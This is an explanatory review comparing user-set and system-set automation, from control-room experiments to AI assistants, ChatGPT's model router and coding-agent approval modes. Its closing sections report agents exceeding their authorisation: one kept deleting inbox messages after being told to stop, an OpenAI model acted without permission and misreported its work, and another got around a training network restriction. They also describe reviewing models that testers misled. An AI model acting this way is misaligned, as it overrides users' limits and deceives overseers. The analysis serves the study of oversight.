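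| Kidwell and colleagues | Students | Supervising vehicles | Performance | Better with operator control | Higher with operator control | More confidence with operator control |
| Li and colleagues | Students | Moving a robot arm | Performance | Best with the hybrid in routine scenarios | Lower with the hybrid in routine scenarios | Hybrid preferred to fixed and adaptive automation |

Other experiments described earlier do not resolve the disagreement. Participants in the experiment by Morris and colleagues did better when the system decided, but Hancock's pilots found that arrangement more demanding.

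The more recent experiment with Army aviators at USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, compared adaptive automation with a hybrid in which the system detected when help was needed and then suggested a change. It does not show how well the aviators would have done if they had needed to recognize this themselves.

### What groups of 12 or 18 can detect

When an experiment finds no significant difference in performance, the two arrangements may be equally good, or the groups may have been too small to show which is better. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, helps researchers judge whether the groups were too small. The table applies to experiments in which different people use each arrangement and researchers use the usual 5% threshold for significance.

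| People in each group | True difference that the experiment would detect 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 standard deviations | 22% |
| 18 | 0.96 standard deviations | 31% |
| 64 | 0.5 standard deviations | 80% |

If the 36 people in the process-control experiment were divided equally, with 12 in each group, the experiment would miss a medium-sized difference in performance (half a standard deviation) nearly four times out of five. A difference of that size could easily matter in a plant, so "no clear difference" is weak evidence that the arrangements are equally good.

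In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, workload ratings were 15 points higher with the button than with the brain-wave system, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25. The ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so with 18 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 14 points. The button was probably more demanding, but the difference could have been modest or very large.

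The comparison between brain-wave control and its yoked group is even less certain. The interval runs from a reduction of about 16 points to an increase of about 7, so the brain signals could have helped a lot or done some harm. If the true benefit was the observed 4.7 points, detecting it reliably would take about 200 people in each group.

Small groups also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. With 12 people in each group, a difference has to be about 0.85 standard deviations in the sample to be significant. If a performance trigger really increased fatigue by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would either find no significant increase or overstate it by at least two-thirds. This applies whether a result favours operator control or system control.

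Researchers need fewer people if each person uses both arrangements. If people's scores under the two arrangements had a correlation of 0.7, about 21 people would be enough to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation, compared with 128 people split into two groups. The aviators each worked under all the conditions in their experiment. But what people learn from one arrangement can affect how they use the next, so researchers have to vary the order.

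### Why the results may differ

Chance could explain much of the disagreement, but the experiments also differed in how much effort it took to get help. Bailey's students had to decide again every time they wanted another ten seconds of help. Someone running a plant may be able to choose a level of automation and leave it there for much longer. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that commanding automation adds less workload than doing the task manually. That was probably not true for most of Bailey's students, because the button relieved them of only about 7% of the tracking, and their workload was 13 points higher than that of partners who got the same relief without asking. The result is good evidence against short periods of help that operators must keep requesting, but not against adaptable automation in general.

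The quality of the trigger matters too. In the process-control experiment, the performance trigger was more stressful than the event trigger, so testing only one of them would have led to a different assessment of adaptive automation. Kidwell's and Li's experiments both used a performance trigger, and their results may reflect the drawbacks of that trigger more than any problem with letting a system make changes. Bailey's result is harder to explain this way, because workload was lower when the system made the changes, even though the brain-wave trigger had no significant advantage over yoked switching.

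The task may determine whether the operator has useful knowledge to contribute. In Bailey's tracking task, a student could see the circle drifting but had little else to consider. When supervising vehicles, an operator may know which images are urgent and which routes will soon need attention. A performance score does not include this information, which may be why operator control improved performance in Kidwell's experiment.

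Work by the same Air Force laboratory suggests another reason. In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun (2013) describe experiments in which people assigned new imaging jobs to vehicles and then replanned the routes. People finished both steps faster when the levels of automation were similar than when one was high and the other low. In a follow-up with more demanding work, the mixed levels seemed to cause mode errors. A trigger that raises the automation level of only one task could create such a mix without the operator wanting it.

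Raising the level can also be the wrong response to slow work. In an earlier experiment in the same simulation, people planned routes more slowly when automation was high, because they spent time checking an aid that sometimes made mistakes. A system that raised the level because someone was slow could make that person slower still, and nothing would then trigger it to lower the level again. An operator who knows he is checking the aid's work might choose to plan the route himself.

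To separate these explanations, researchers would have to keep the amount of automation the same in both groups. Participants could control the changes in one group and a well-tested trigger could control them in the other, with the same levels of automation and no fixed ten-second limit. Giving each participant a yoked partner, who receives the same changes at the same times, would show whether the participants or the trigger chose good moments. The experiment should also include automation failures, which are likely to reveal the drawbacks of an arrangement that does well only by using more automation.

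## AI assistants that judge how much help to give

An assistant for e-mail, programming or general questions has to judge what the user wants and whether help would be welcome now, rather than an operator's workload. Most recent assistants use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and code. Some wait for a request. Others, without being asked, make suggestions, edit a file or choose how much reasoning to put into an answer. In experiments, programmers liked unrequested suggestions that were easy to ignore, but liked them less when they came too often. OpenAI let software choose which model answered users of its chatbot ChatGPT, but brought back manual choices within about a week.

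### When acting is worth the risk

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, gives a rule for when a program should act without being asked. His example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

The rule depends on the value of four possible outcomes. The values here are invented:

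| | User wants the appointment | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Program acts | 1 | 0 |
| Program does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Doing nothing is worth 0.4 when the user wants the appointment, because the user can still make it by hand. If p is the probability that the user wants it, acting has an expected value of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, and doing nothing has an expected value of p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1. The two are equal at a threshold, p*:

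p* = C / (C + B)

C is how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, here 1 − 0 = 1. B is how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The threshold is therefore 1 / 1.6 = 0.625, so the program should act only if its estimated probability that the user wants the appointment is above 62.5%.

Suppose the user is concentrating on something else, so that an unwanted appointment window is worth −0.5 instead of 0. C rises to 1.5, which raises the threshold to 1.5 / 2.1, or about 0.71. Horvitz puts his values on a scale from 0 to 1, but a negative value also works because the threshold depends only on the differences between values.

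Being busy can also lower the threshold. Someone rushing to arrange a meeting loses more if the program does nothing. If that outcome is worth only 0.1, B rises to 0.9 and the threshold falls to 0.53. Knowing only that a user is busy therefore doesn't settle whether the program should act more or less readily.

The program can also ask the user. Suppose a question is worth 0.85 if the user wants the appointment and 0.8 if not. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 31%, ask if it is between 31% and 84%, and act if it is above 84%. But if the interruption reduces the values of asking to 0.7 and 0.5, the two thresholds meet at 62.5%, and asking is never the best choice. Asking a busy operator for consent has the same drawback.

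The rule works only if the probability is accurate. Horvitz's team first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of which were relevant to the calendar. If only a tenth of a user's messages are relevant, a program that assumes half are will overestimate the probability. When it calculates 70%, the correct figure is about 21%, well below the threshold. LookOut could reduce this problem by continuing to learn from the user's own mail.

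LookOut was also designed to reduce the trouble caused by wrong guesses. If it could not identify a meeting's exact time, it displayed the right week instead of guessing an hour. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people took longer to read them. If the user ignored a question, it apologised and disappeared. Users could also start it by clicking an icon, and they could set the thresholds for asking and acting. Horvitz did not test whether LookOut helped people schedule meetings faster or with fewer mistakes.

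### Offering help to programmers

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that offered suggestions while people wrote code. Each of the 65 students spent 20 minutes with this assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant, doing tasks such as adding features to an online store or working with unfamiliar software packages.

The assistant made suggestions mainly in response to pauses and errors. It offered them when a student had been idle for five seconds, provided at least 20 seconds had passed since the last suggestion or chat. It also responded immediately if the student ran the code and got an error. It made no suggestions while the student was typing a message or looking at an earlier suggestion. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary, which the student could open or ignore.

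Chen and colleagues compared three versions, each with a different group of students. One version could show a preview of a suggested change inside the student's code. Another had no preview but made suggestions more often.

| Version | Minimum wait between suggestions | Suggestions at a time | Increase in tests passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 s | 3 | 18% | 90% |
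| With preview | 20 s | 3 | 12% | 80% |
| Frequent | 5 s | 5 | 12% | 47% |

All three increases were statistically significant. Students with the frequent version opened more suggestions than those with the basic one (9.5 against 6.4 per task) but copied fewer into their code (2.1 against 3.1). Neither difference was statistically significant. The frequent version also lacked some of the guidance in the instructions to the language model, so timing alone may not explain its lower popularity.

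The comparison with ordinary chat has a bigger problem, which is that only the proactive assistant could read the student's code. With ordinary chat, students had to paste their code in or describe it. One student said the proactive assistant was better because it "had more context". The improvement may therefore have come from access to the code, and an assistant with the same access that waited for a request might have helped just as much. Comparing adaptive automation with no automation has the same problem.

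A second experiment avoided much of this problem by using the same language model and basic instructions in every condition. Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 computer science students write three small programs. In one condition, the assistant responded only to requests, including comments in the code. In another, it could also send messages or edit the code without being asked. In the third, it could do the same, but also had a visible cursor, showed what it was doing, and could attach conversations to particular lines.

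The triggers were 30 seconds of inactivity, finishing a block of code, running the program, pasting several lines, writing a comment, and keeping text selected for 15 seconds. After each trigger, the language model decided whether to respond and how. If the student ignored an offer made after a pause or a selection, the assistant waited longer the next time.

| Average | On request | Proactive | Proactive and visible |
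|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Aware of what the assistant was doing (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Time to read and deal with a response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |

Pu and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusions that proactive help made people more efficient and that making the assistant visible reduced disruption. Students dealt with each response faster when the assistant was proactive, but they did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The responses may have been quicker to handle because many contained little more than, for example, an acknowledgement that a block of code was complete. The difference in disruption between the two proactive versions was not significant either. There is much stronger evidence that both versions felt more disruptive than an assistant that waited for requests.

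Students made use of 53% of the assistant's 398 interventions, ignored or missed 35%, and found 12% disruptive. If "made use of" means "wanted", 53% is below the 62.5% threshold in the calendar example. But a message that a student can ignore does much less harm than an unwanted appointment. If an unwanted message is given a value of 0.8 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 25%, and a 53% chance of being useful is enough to justify sending it. An unwanted change to the code may do much more harm, so messages and code changes should have separate thresholds.

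Students engaged with 73% of the interventions triggered by pasting several lines and 67% of those triggered by running the program. They ignored about half of those that came when they finished a block. They engaged with 69% of those triggered by comments, but one student wrote comments as private notes, not as instructions. Inactivity was a poor sign of low workload, because students who stopped typing were often thinking hard about a problem.

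Pu and colleagues recommend that assistants adapt to the stage of the work, since more disruptions occurred while students were writing new code than at any other stage. But that stage accounted for 33% of disruptions and 38% of interactions, so an interaction was no more likely to be disruptive then than at other times. The debugging figures support their recommendation better. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions but only 7% of disruptions, probably because a student who has just seen an error expects help with it.

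Even when the assistant asked first, the student did not always stay in control. In one exchange, the assistant asked who should write a line of code. The student offered to, and the assistant agreed but wrote the line itself.

### Explaining more or less according to trust

An assistant can also vary how it presents its advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) proposed giving people reasons to believe the assistant when they trusted it too little and reasons to doubt it when they trusted it too much. They tested this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

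Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they chose an answer, saw the assistant's answer and confidence level, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. In most of the experiments, the assistant was a simulation that was right 71% or 64% of the time.

When doctors disagreed with the assistant, their trust in it made a large difference to whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

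Srinivasan and Thomason therefore used the last trust rating as the trigger. If it was below 5, the assistant explained why its answer might be right. If it was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, they compared 30 people who received these explanations with 30 who did not:

| Measure | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
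| Correct advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

The experiments with the simulated assistant gave similar results. Showing explanations for every problem helped less and made the doctors' decisions worse. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also made them less likely to accept wrong advice when their trust was high. A message that the assistant was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

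This is good evidence that occasional explanations can help, but weaker evidence that trust ratings identify the right moments for them. Explanations may work better when they are rare because people pay more attention to them. A yoked group could have tested this by receiving the same number of explanations at moments unrelated to their own trust. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, and no group had that wait without an explanation when trust was low, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time to think.

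In practice, users do not rate an assistant after every answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, such as how often the assistant had recently been right. They scored the estimates with F1, which combines the share of low-trust or high-trust moments that a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and no method scored above 0.5. If both shares were 0.5, the assistant would miss half of the moments that called for an explanation, and half of its interventions would be mistakes. Some of these mistakes could do harm, because a distrustful person who is given reasons to doubt a correct answer may become even more likely to reject it.

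High trust can also be justified. Doctors were right 74% of the time without help, so they had reason to be cautious with an assistant that was right 71% of the time. With a much more accurate assistant, a trust rating of 9 could be sensible. As Srinivasan and Thomason suggest, a better trigger would compare the user's trust with the assistant's actual reliability.

### ChatGPT's model router

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, it used software to decide how much reasoning each question needed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a program called a router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model.

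GPT-5's router chose a model based on the type of conversation, how complex the question was, whether the answer needed tools, and the user's wording, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that users would not need to choose the "right" model.

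VentureBeat reported in *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* that OpenAI removed all of ChatGPT's earlier models at the same time. Many users objected. Fortune (2025) quoted Anand Chowdhary, the cofounder of a software company, on the router: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and raised usage limits.

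Within about a week, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected most users to want Auto. Paying users also got the older model GPT-4o back and could use a new setting to restore GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

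These reactions do not show that people object to a system choosing for them, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. heise online's *GPT-5 too unfriendly* reports that some users disliked the new model's tone, while others had problems with the automatic switching. A user who missed GPT-4o might have been just as unhappy if GPT-5 had come with a manual switch from the start.

OpenAI made a larger change on 11 December 2025, when it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this would "maximize choice", but attributes the decision to cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues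 that people have learned to expect faster products to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them when a slower answer is worth the wait.

For those users, the choice of model had become adaptable, meaning they could get more reasoning only by asking for it. Free users already had a Thinking option, so the December change gave them no new choice of model, but it removed the help for people who did not know a question needed more reasoning or did not think to select that option.

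Automatic switching became less prominent for subscribers on higher plans. In March 2026, OpenAI changed the menu to offer Instant, Thinking and, on some plans, Pro, and moved Auto to a settings page, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* describes the same arrangement for a later model, in which users can turn automatic switching on or off. In a release note of 9 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) extended the controls from text chat to voice, letting people choose both the model and how much reasoning it did. It is unclear whether automatic switching is still available alongside these controls.

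Horvitz's rule helps explain why users and a company might want different settings. Suppose the reasoning model takes 40 seconds longer, and a poor quick answer takes the user three minutes to notice and correct. If the reasoning model always avoids that problem, the user benefits from it when the chance of a poor quick answer exceeds 40 / 180, or 22%. If the company counts its computing costs as equivalent to another 50 seconds, its threshold is 50%. When the chance is between 22% and 50%, the company would choose the fast model, but the user would be better off with the reasoning model. Users can correct this by selecting the reasoning model themselves, but only if they suspect that the quick answer is poor.

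The router gets useful training feedback when a user switches models after a bad answer, but not when the user believes the answer. Hiding the manual choice of model would also leave OpenAI with fewer examples of what users prefer. LookOut relied on manual choices too, since it learned partly from the times users opened the calendar themselves.

### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

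Rouse's argument for system initiative is weaker here. A pilot may have only a second or two to respond to an engine failure, while someone using a chatbot can usually stop and think about what to ask. The assistant can often wait or ask a question without causing an accident. Brain signals would also have limited use, because they might indicate that a programmer is working hard but not which function the programmer is trying to write.

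There is still a good argument for the assistant to take initiative when users do not know what to ask. One of Chen's participants was unsure what to request from the ordinary chat assistant, and others valued suggestions about errors they had not noticed. These users are more like an operator who has missed a failure than one who is overloaded. If the assistant detects a bug that the programmer has missed, pointing it out may be useful even when the programmer has plenty of time.

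People can state their intent more easily than how strained they are. A programmer can type "only fix the error message", and an assistant that follows this instruction does not have to guess from pauses how much help to give. But people often leave part of their intent unstated, so an assistant can do the wrong task well. For example, accurate corrections to a function are useless if the programmer is about to replace it.

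Users of AI assistants can also fail to notice changes they did not request. Pu's students were less aware of what the assistant was doing when it was proactive than when it waited for requests. Similarly, a user who does not know which model the router chose cannot judge how carefully to check the answer. Suppose the fast model is right on 80% of hard questions and the reasoning model on 95%. A user who knows which one answered can spend most of their checking time on the fast model's answers.

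The concern that people lose track of work they no longer do also applies to AI assistants. Some of Pu's students felt that they understood the code less when the assistant wrote more of it. Neither programming experiment measured understanding, for example by asking students to repair the program later without help. An assistant might help people pass more tests now but leave them less able to fix the program later. Switching the assistant on or off would then solve only part of the problem.

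Experiments with AI assistants also need the controls that earlier researchers developed for adaptive automation. To test whether an assistant chooses good moments to make suggestions, researchers could give each programmer a yoked partner, who would receive suggestions at the same times as the programmer. The partner's suggestions would have to be about the partner's own code, because otherwise they would be irrelevant as well as badly timed. A third group could use an assistant that had the same access to the code but made suggestions only on request. Comparing this group with the first would show whether unrequested suggestions add any benefit beyond having good help available.

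## AI agents whose independence the user sets

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out many steps on a computer. If a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it reads the relevant files, edits some of them, runs commands to test the result, and tries again if a test fails. Some of these steps can do damage, for example by deleting files or sending out private data, so the programmer has to decide how much the agent may do before it stops for approval. If only the programmer can change this limit, the agent is adaptable automation.

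### The settings on offer

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let users choose among several settings. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from June 2026.

| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves nearly every action | Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network access | Read-only mode asks before edits, commands and network access |
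| The user approves some categories | One mode edits files in the project folder freely but asks before most other commands | The standard setting edits files and runs commands in the project folder, but asks before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network |
| Another model reviews actions | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| The agent runs unattended | One mode skips nearly all prompts and checks | Full access removes the prompts and the limits on what the agent can reach |

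Codex has separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it has to ask the user. The operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, which normally lets it change files only in the project folder and blocks network access. A user can turn off every prompt but keep the sandbox, so the agent works without stopping to ask but can't delete anything in other folders. In Claude Code, users can add rules that allow an action, block it, or require the agent to ask first. Blocking rules apply in every mode.

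The starting mode matters because it sets the agent's independence for anyone who never changes it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, users at first had to turn on auto mode themselves. By November 2026, most new sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor started in it. Many users now begin with another model reviewing the agent's actions, whether or not they would have chosen that.

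### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code when it still started in Manual mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Many of these users chose more automation as they gained experience, unlike the plant operators who stayed with manual control until it failed.

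Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but do so by watching the work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each action.

That is plausible, but interruptions are a rough measure of oversight. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct Claude or supply missing technical information, and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns. New users could also refuse an action when Claude asked for approval, so they had less need to interrupt.

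Experience may not explain the whole change either. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred more automation from the start.

Company logs record what users chose, but not whether they chose well. Suppose two programmers turn on automatic approval. One is working on a copy of a project that he can restore in a minute, and the other on a shop's live customer database. Their approval rates are identical, but the second is taking a much greater risk. Logs can also miss some supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports, based on interviews, that developers also set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, and reviewed its work afterwards.

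Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. A better model or product would produce both changes, so they don't show that intervening less improved the work. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can limit its own independence by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

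| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these stops were for information that only the user might have, such as which of two designs they preferred, whereas a permission prompt appears because an action falls into a certain category. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

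Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Claude Code's auto mode partly conflicts with the second preference because it encourages Claude to keep going without asking clarifying questions. A user who chooses it to avoid permission prompts may also get fewer useful questions.

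### Approving without reading

Asking for approval protects users only if they consider the request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Some of this may be sensible, since the types differed in risk. The figure was 36% for internet access and connected tools, but still 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

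Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Reviewing the code later can't undo a command that has already deleted data or exposed a password. Developers who gave agents more independence also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received.

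In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

These are people's own reports, and people may not know when their attention lapses. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people, found that users could describe having paid less attention to an agent but might not notice it at the time.

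Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among Claude Code users. The rate doesn't prove that users approve without thinking, because most requests may be harmless. A better measure would be the share of harmful requests they refuse.

Some requests are also hard to judge even when the user reads them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a short command to run a script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had turned on automatic approval. We can't tell from these reports how much automatic approval increased the risk, because we don't know how many people used it without trouble.

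### Letting another model review the requests

In the middle arrangements, a second model reviews actions that could do harm, approving most and blocking others, and the user is involved only occasionally. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the user starts getting prompts again after the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total.

Of the ways of dividing authority described earlier, this arrangement is closest to rules set in advance. But the company writes most of the rules, much as a ship's commander did for the operators of Aegis, though users can add their own. A model then has to interpret them. It is a hybrid arrangement because the user chooses the mode, but the system can return decisions to the user without being asked.

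*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a model to review agents' actions internally. In its illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests.

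The main argument for this arrangement is that constant requests for approval lead people to make less safe choices. Trębacz and colleagues found that some OpenAI employees had switched to full access or written very broad rules, such as one that allowed every command beginning with "python".

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewing model refused 90% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. If five of the 720 requests went too far and the model did equally well on them, it would approve about one such request in every 20,000 actions. A tired user who approved everything would let through ten in the same number of actions. But real cases may be harder to detect than artificial ones, and testers found ways to mislead the model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the model doesn't guarantee security and can't be relied on to catch an agent that hides its intentions.

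*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set its own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

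The group that set its own rules blocked the least unrequested activity, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewing model. The rules were seldom too permissive. People chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

This is evidence that rules that mostly postpone the decision don't help much. It is weaker evidence for requiring the user to approve every action, because 18 requests are few enough to read. A programmer who gets hundreds in a session may do much worse.

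A system could also learn when to ask. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, which Shukla and colleagues designed to use a developer's earlier decisions and feedback to adjust when a coding agent asks for more input. This is closer to adaptive automation, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. If a tired programmer approves 50 requests without reading them, a system that treats those approvals as a preference will ask even less often.

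### When the agent does not keep to the setting

A setting helps only if the agent stays within it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction depended on the agent's compliance, whereas a sandbox or a blocking rule restricts the agent from outside. According to Claude Code's documentation, the reviewing model in auto mode enforces limits that the user states in conversation, but a limit can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule for anything that must not happen.

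On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over this problem. It had planned to release the model in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued with tasks without asking the user for permission during internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

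The inaccurate reports matter as much as the unauthorised actions. Users decide how much independence to give an agent partly from its reports on its work, so a false report may lead them to give it more independence when they should give it less.

Mint also reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. An agent that tries to get around a refusal may finish more work, but the user can rely less on the setting they chose. The news reports don't say how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authorisation, so they show that the problem can occur in an advanced model but not how common it is in agents people already use.

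Outside restrictions can fail too. On 20 September, another OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. A user who relies on interrupting an agent faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the agent can do a lot before the user notices and reacts.

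### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people either to set an agent's independence themselves or to have a system set it, and then measured the quality of their work. Yan's experiment comes closest, but it measured whether people blocked unrequested actions and completed the required ones, not how good the results were.

Random assignment is important because people differ in how they use agents. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave agents, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2%. If developers who give agents more independence produce better code, that may be because they are better programmers or have easier projects.

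Both groups would need the same agent, the same tasks and the same sandbox. A third group with a fixed setting would show whether changing the agent's independence helps at all. Researchers could measure quality by running tests that neither the programmers nor the agent had seen, and by asking the programmers to repair the code a week later without help. They should also plant a few harmful requests in the agent's work and count how many go ahead, since a group could finish sooner just by approving everything.
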